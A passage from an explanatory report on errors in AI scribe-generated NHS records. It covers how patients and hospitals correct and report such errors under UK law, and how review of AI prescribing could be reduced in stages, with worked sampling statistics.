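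Patients can catch some of these errors. Anyone would know that they don't take Prozac, and a patient who expected more migraine medicine would eventually ask for it. Patients are least able to catch errors that depend on documents they have never seen. Someone who reads that they have demyelination has no reason to doubt it unless they have also seen the test report. Healthwatch England warned that errors may stay in the record if the patient doesn't catch them.

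These are individual cases, from a health service in which staff use 27 different scribes, so they don't give an error rate. A broader survey for Healthwatch England found that one in four adults had spotted mistakes in their NHS records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. The mistakes included wrong personal details and missing diagnoses, treatments and medicines. The survey covered all records, however staff had written them, so it doesn't show how much scribes add to the problem. It probably misses many errors, since people who never read their records can't spot mistakes in them.

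The example patient could correct her warfarin dose and confirm her penicillin allergy, but she couldn't know that "the effect settles within a few days" is wrong. Before she leaves, a nurse could ask her, "How much warfarin do you take each day?" That is more likely to reveal the 4 mg dose than handing her a letter and asking whether it looks right.

### Correcting and reporting an error

Suppose a patient notices a week after going home that her records give the wrong dose, 5 mg. By then the error has reached her GP and pharmacy, and correcting it in one place doesn't correct the other copies. Under Articles 16 and 19 of the UK GDPR, the data protection law, she can have inaccurate data about her corrected, and the hospital must notify everyone it sent the data to of the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

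The hospital should first confirm the dose with the anticoagulation clinic and correct the admission note where the error began, because the next draft may use it. The replacement letter should state the error, so that the GP changes the coded medicine list as well as filing the letter. Staff should also mark the old notes as incorrect, so that no later draft or check relies on them.

NHS staff report patient-safety incidents through their own organisation's system, which feeds a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. Problems with medical devices go to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but most scribes are not medical devices. A doctor who fixes a wrong drug name before signing probably won't report it anywhere, because the error harmed nobody. A button beside the draft would let the doctor report these near misses by sending the original and corrected sentences to the hospital's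 safety team.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation into scribes on 6 August 2026. It covers acute hospital care for adults, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The investigators will ask how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm, what safety risks they carry, and how people locally and nationally understand who is accountable for their safety. They expect to report in summer 2027. GP surgeries are outside the main focus, although GPs also use scribes and receive many of the letters hospitals produce.

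### Removing review in stages

If doctors miss so many errors, a health service might ask whether reviewing every document is worth the effort. It could instead reduce review gradually. In a hypothetical pilot, an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

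There is a reasonable case for this design. The pilot tests the idea on a narrow task where mistakes are unlikely to be severe. Doctors can spend more time on each case when they review a small sample than when they routinely approve hundreds. Review is also relaxed only after somebody has looked at the results for a period, whereas most scribe users relax their own review without such a check.

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That assumes the physician notices every error. If physicians caught only one error in three, as in the planted-error experiment, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. Physicians may do better here because acne prescriptions are simpler than patients' messages, but measuring this would require planting errors in the pilot too.

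Suppose a software update introduces a fault that affects one prescription in 50, and a physician checks a sample of 20 a week. Each week's sample has about a 33% chance of including a faulty prescription, so it would take about three weeks on average for one to be sampled. If the physician notices one error in three, finding the fault would take about eight weeks on average. Checking a larger sample after every update would shorten the delay.

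Sánchez describes a trial with 900 patients in which software screened retinal images for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking them. It correctly identified 87.2% of the patients with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, and met targets that its developers had set in advance. The trial measured how often the software was right, whereas a physician's approval shows only whether the physician objected. The acne pilot could measure both by having a second doctor prescribe for some patients without seeing the AI's choice.

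A hospital that wanted to reduce sign-off in the same way could begin with appointment reminders. The warfarin paragraph in a discharge letter would be a poor candidate. To show that fewer than one letter in 1,000 contains a dangerous error about warfarin, the hospital would need about 3,000 letters in a row without one, checked by reviewers who reliably notice such errors. British regulators would also probably treat a program that sends unreviewed letters as a medical device.
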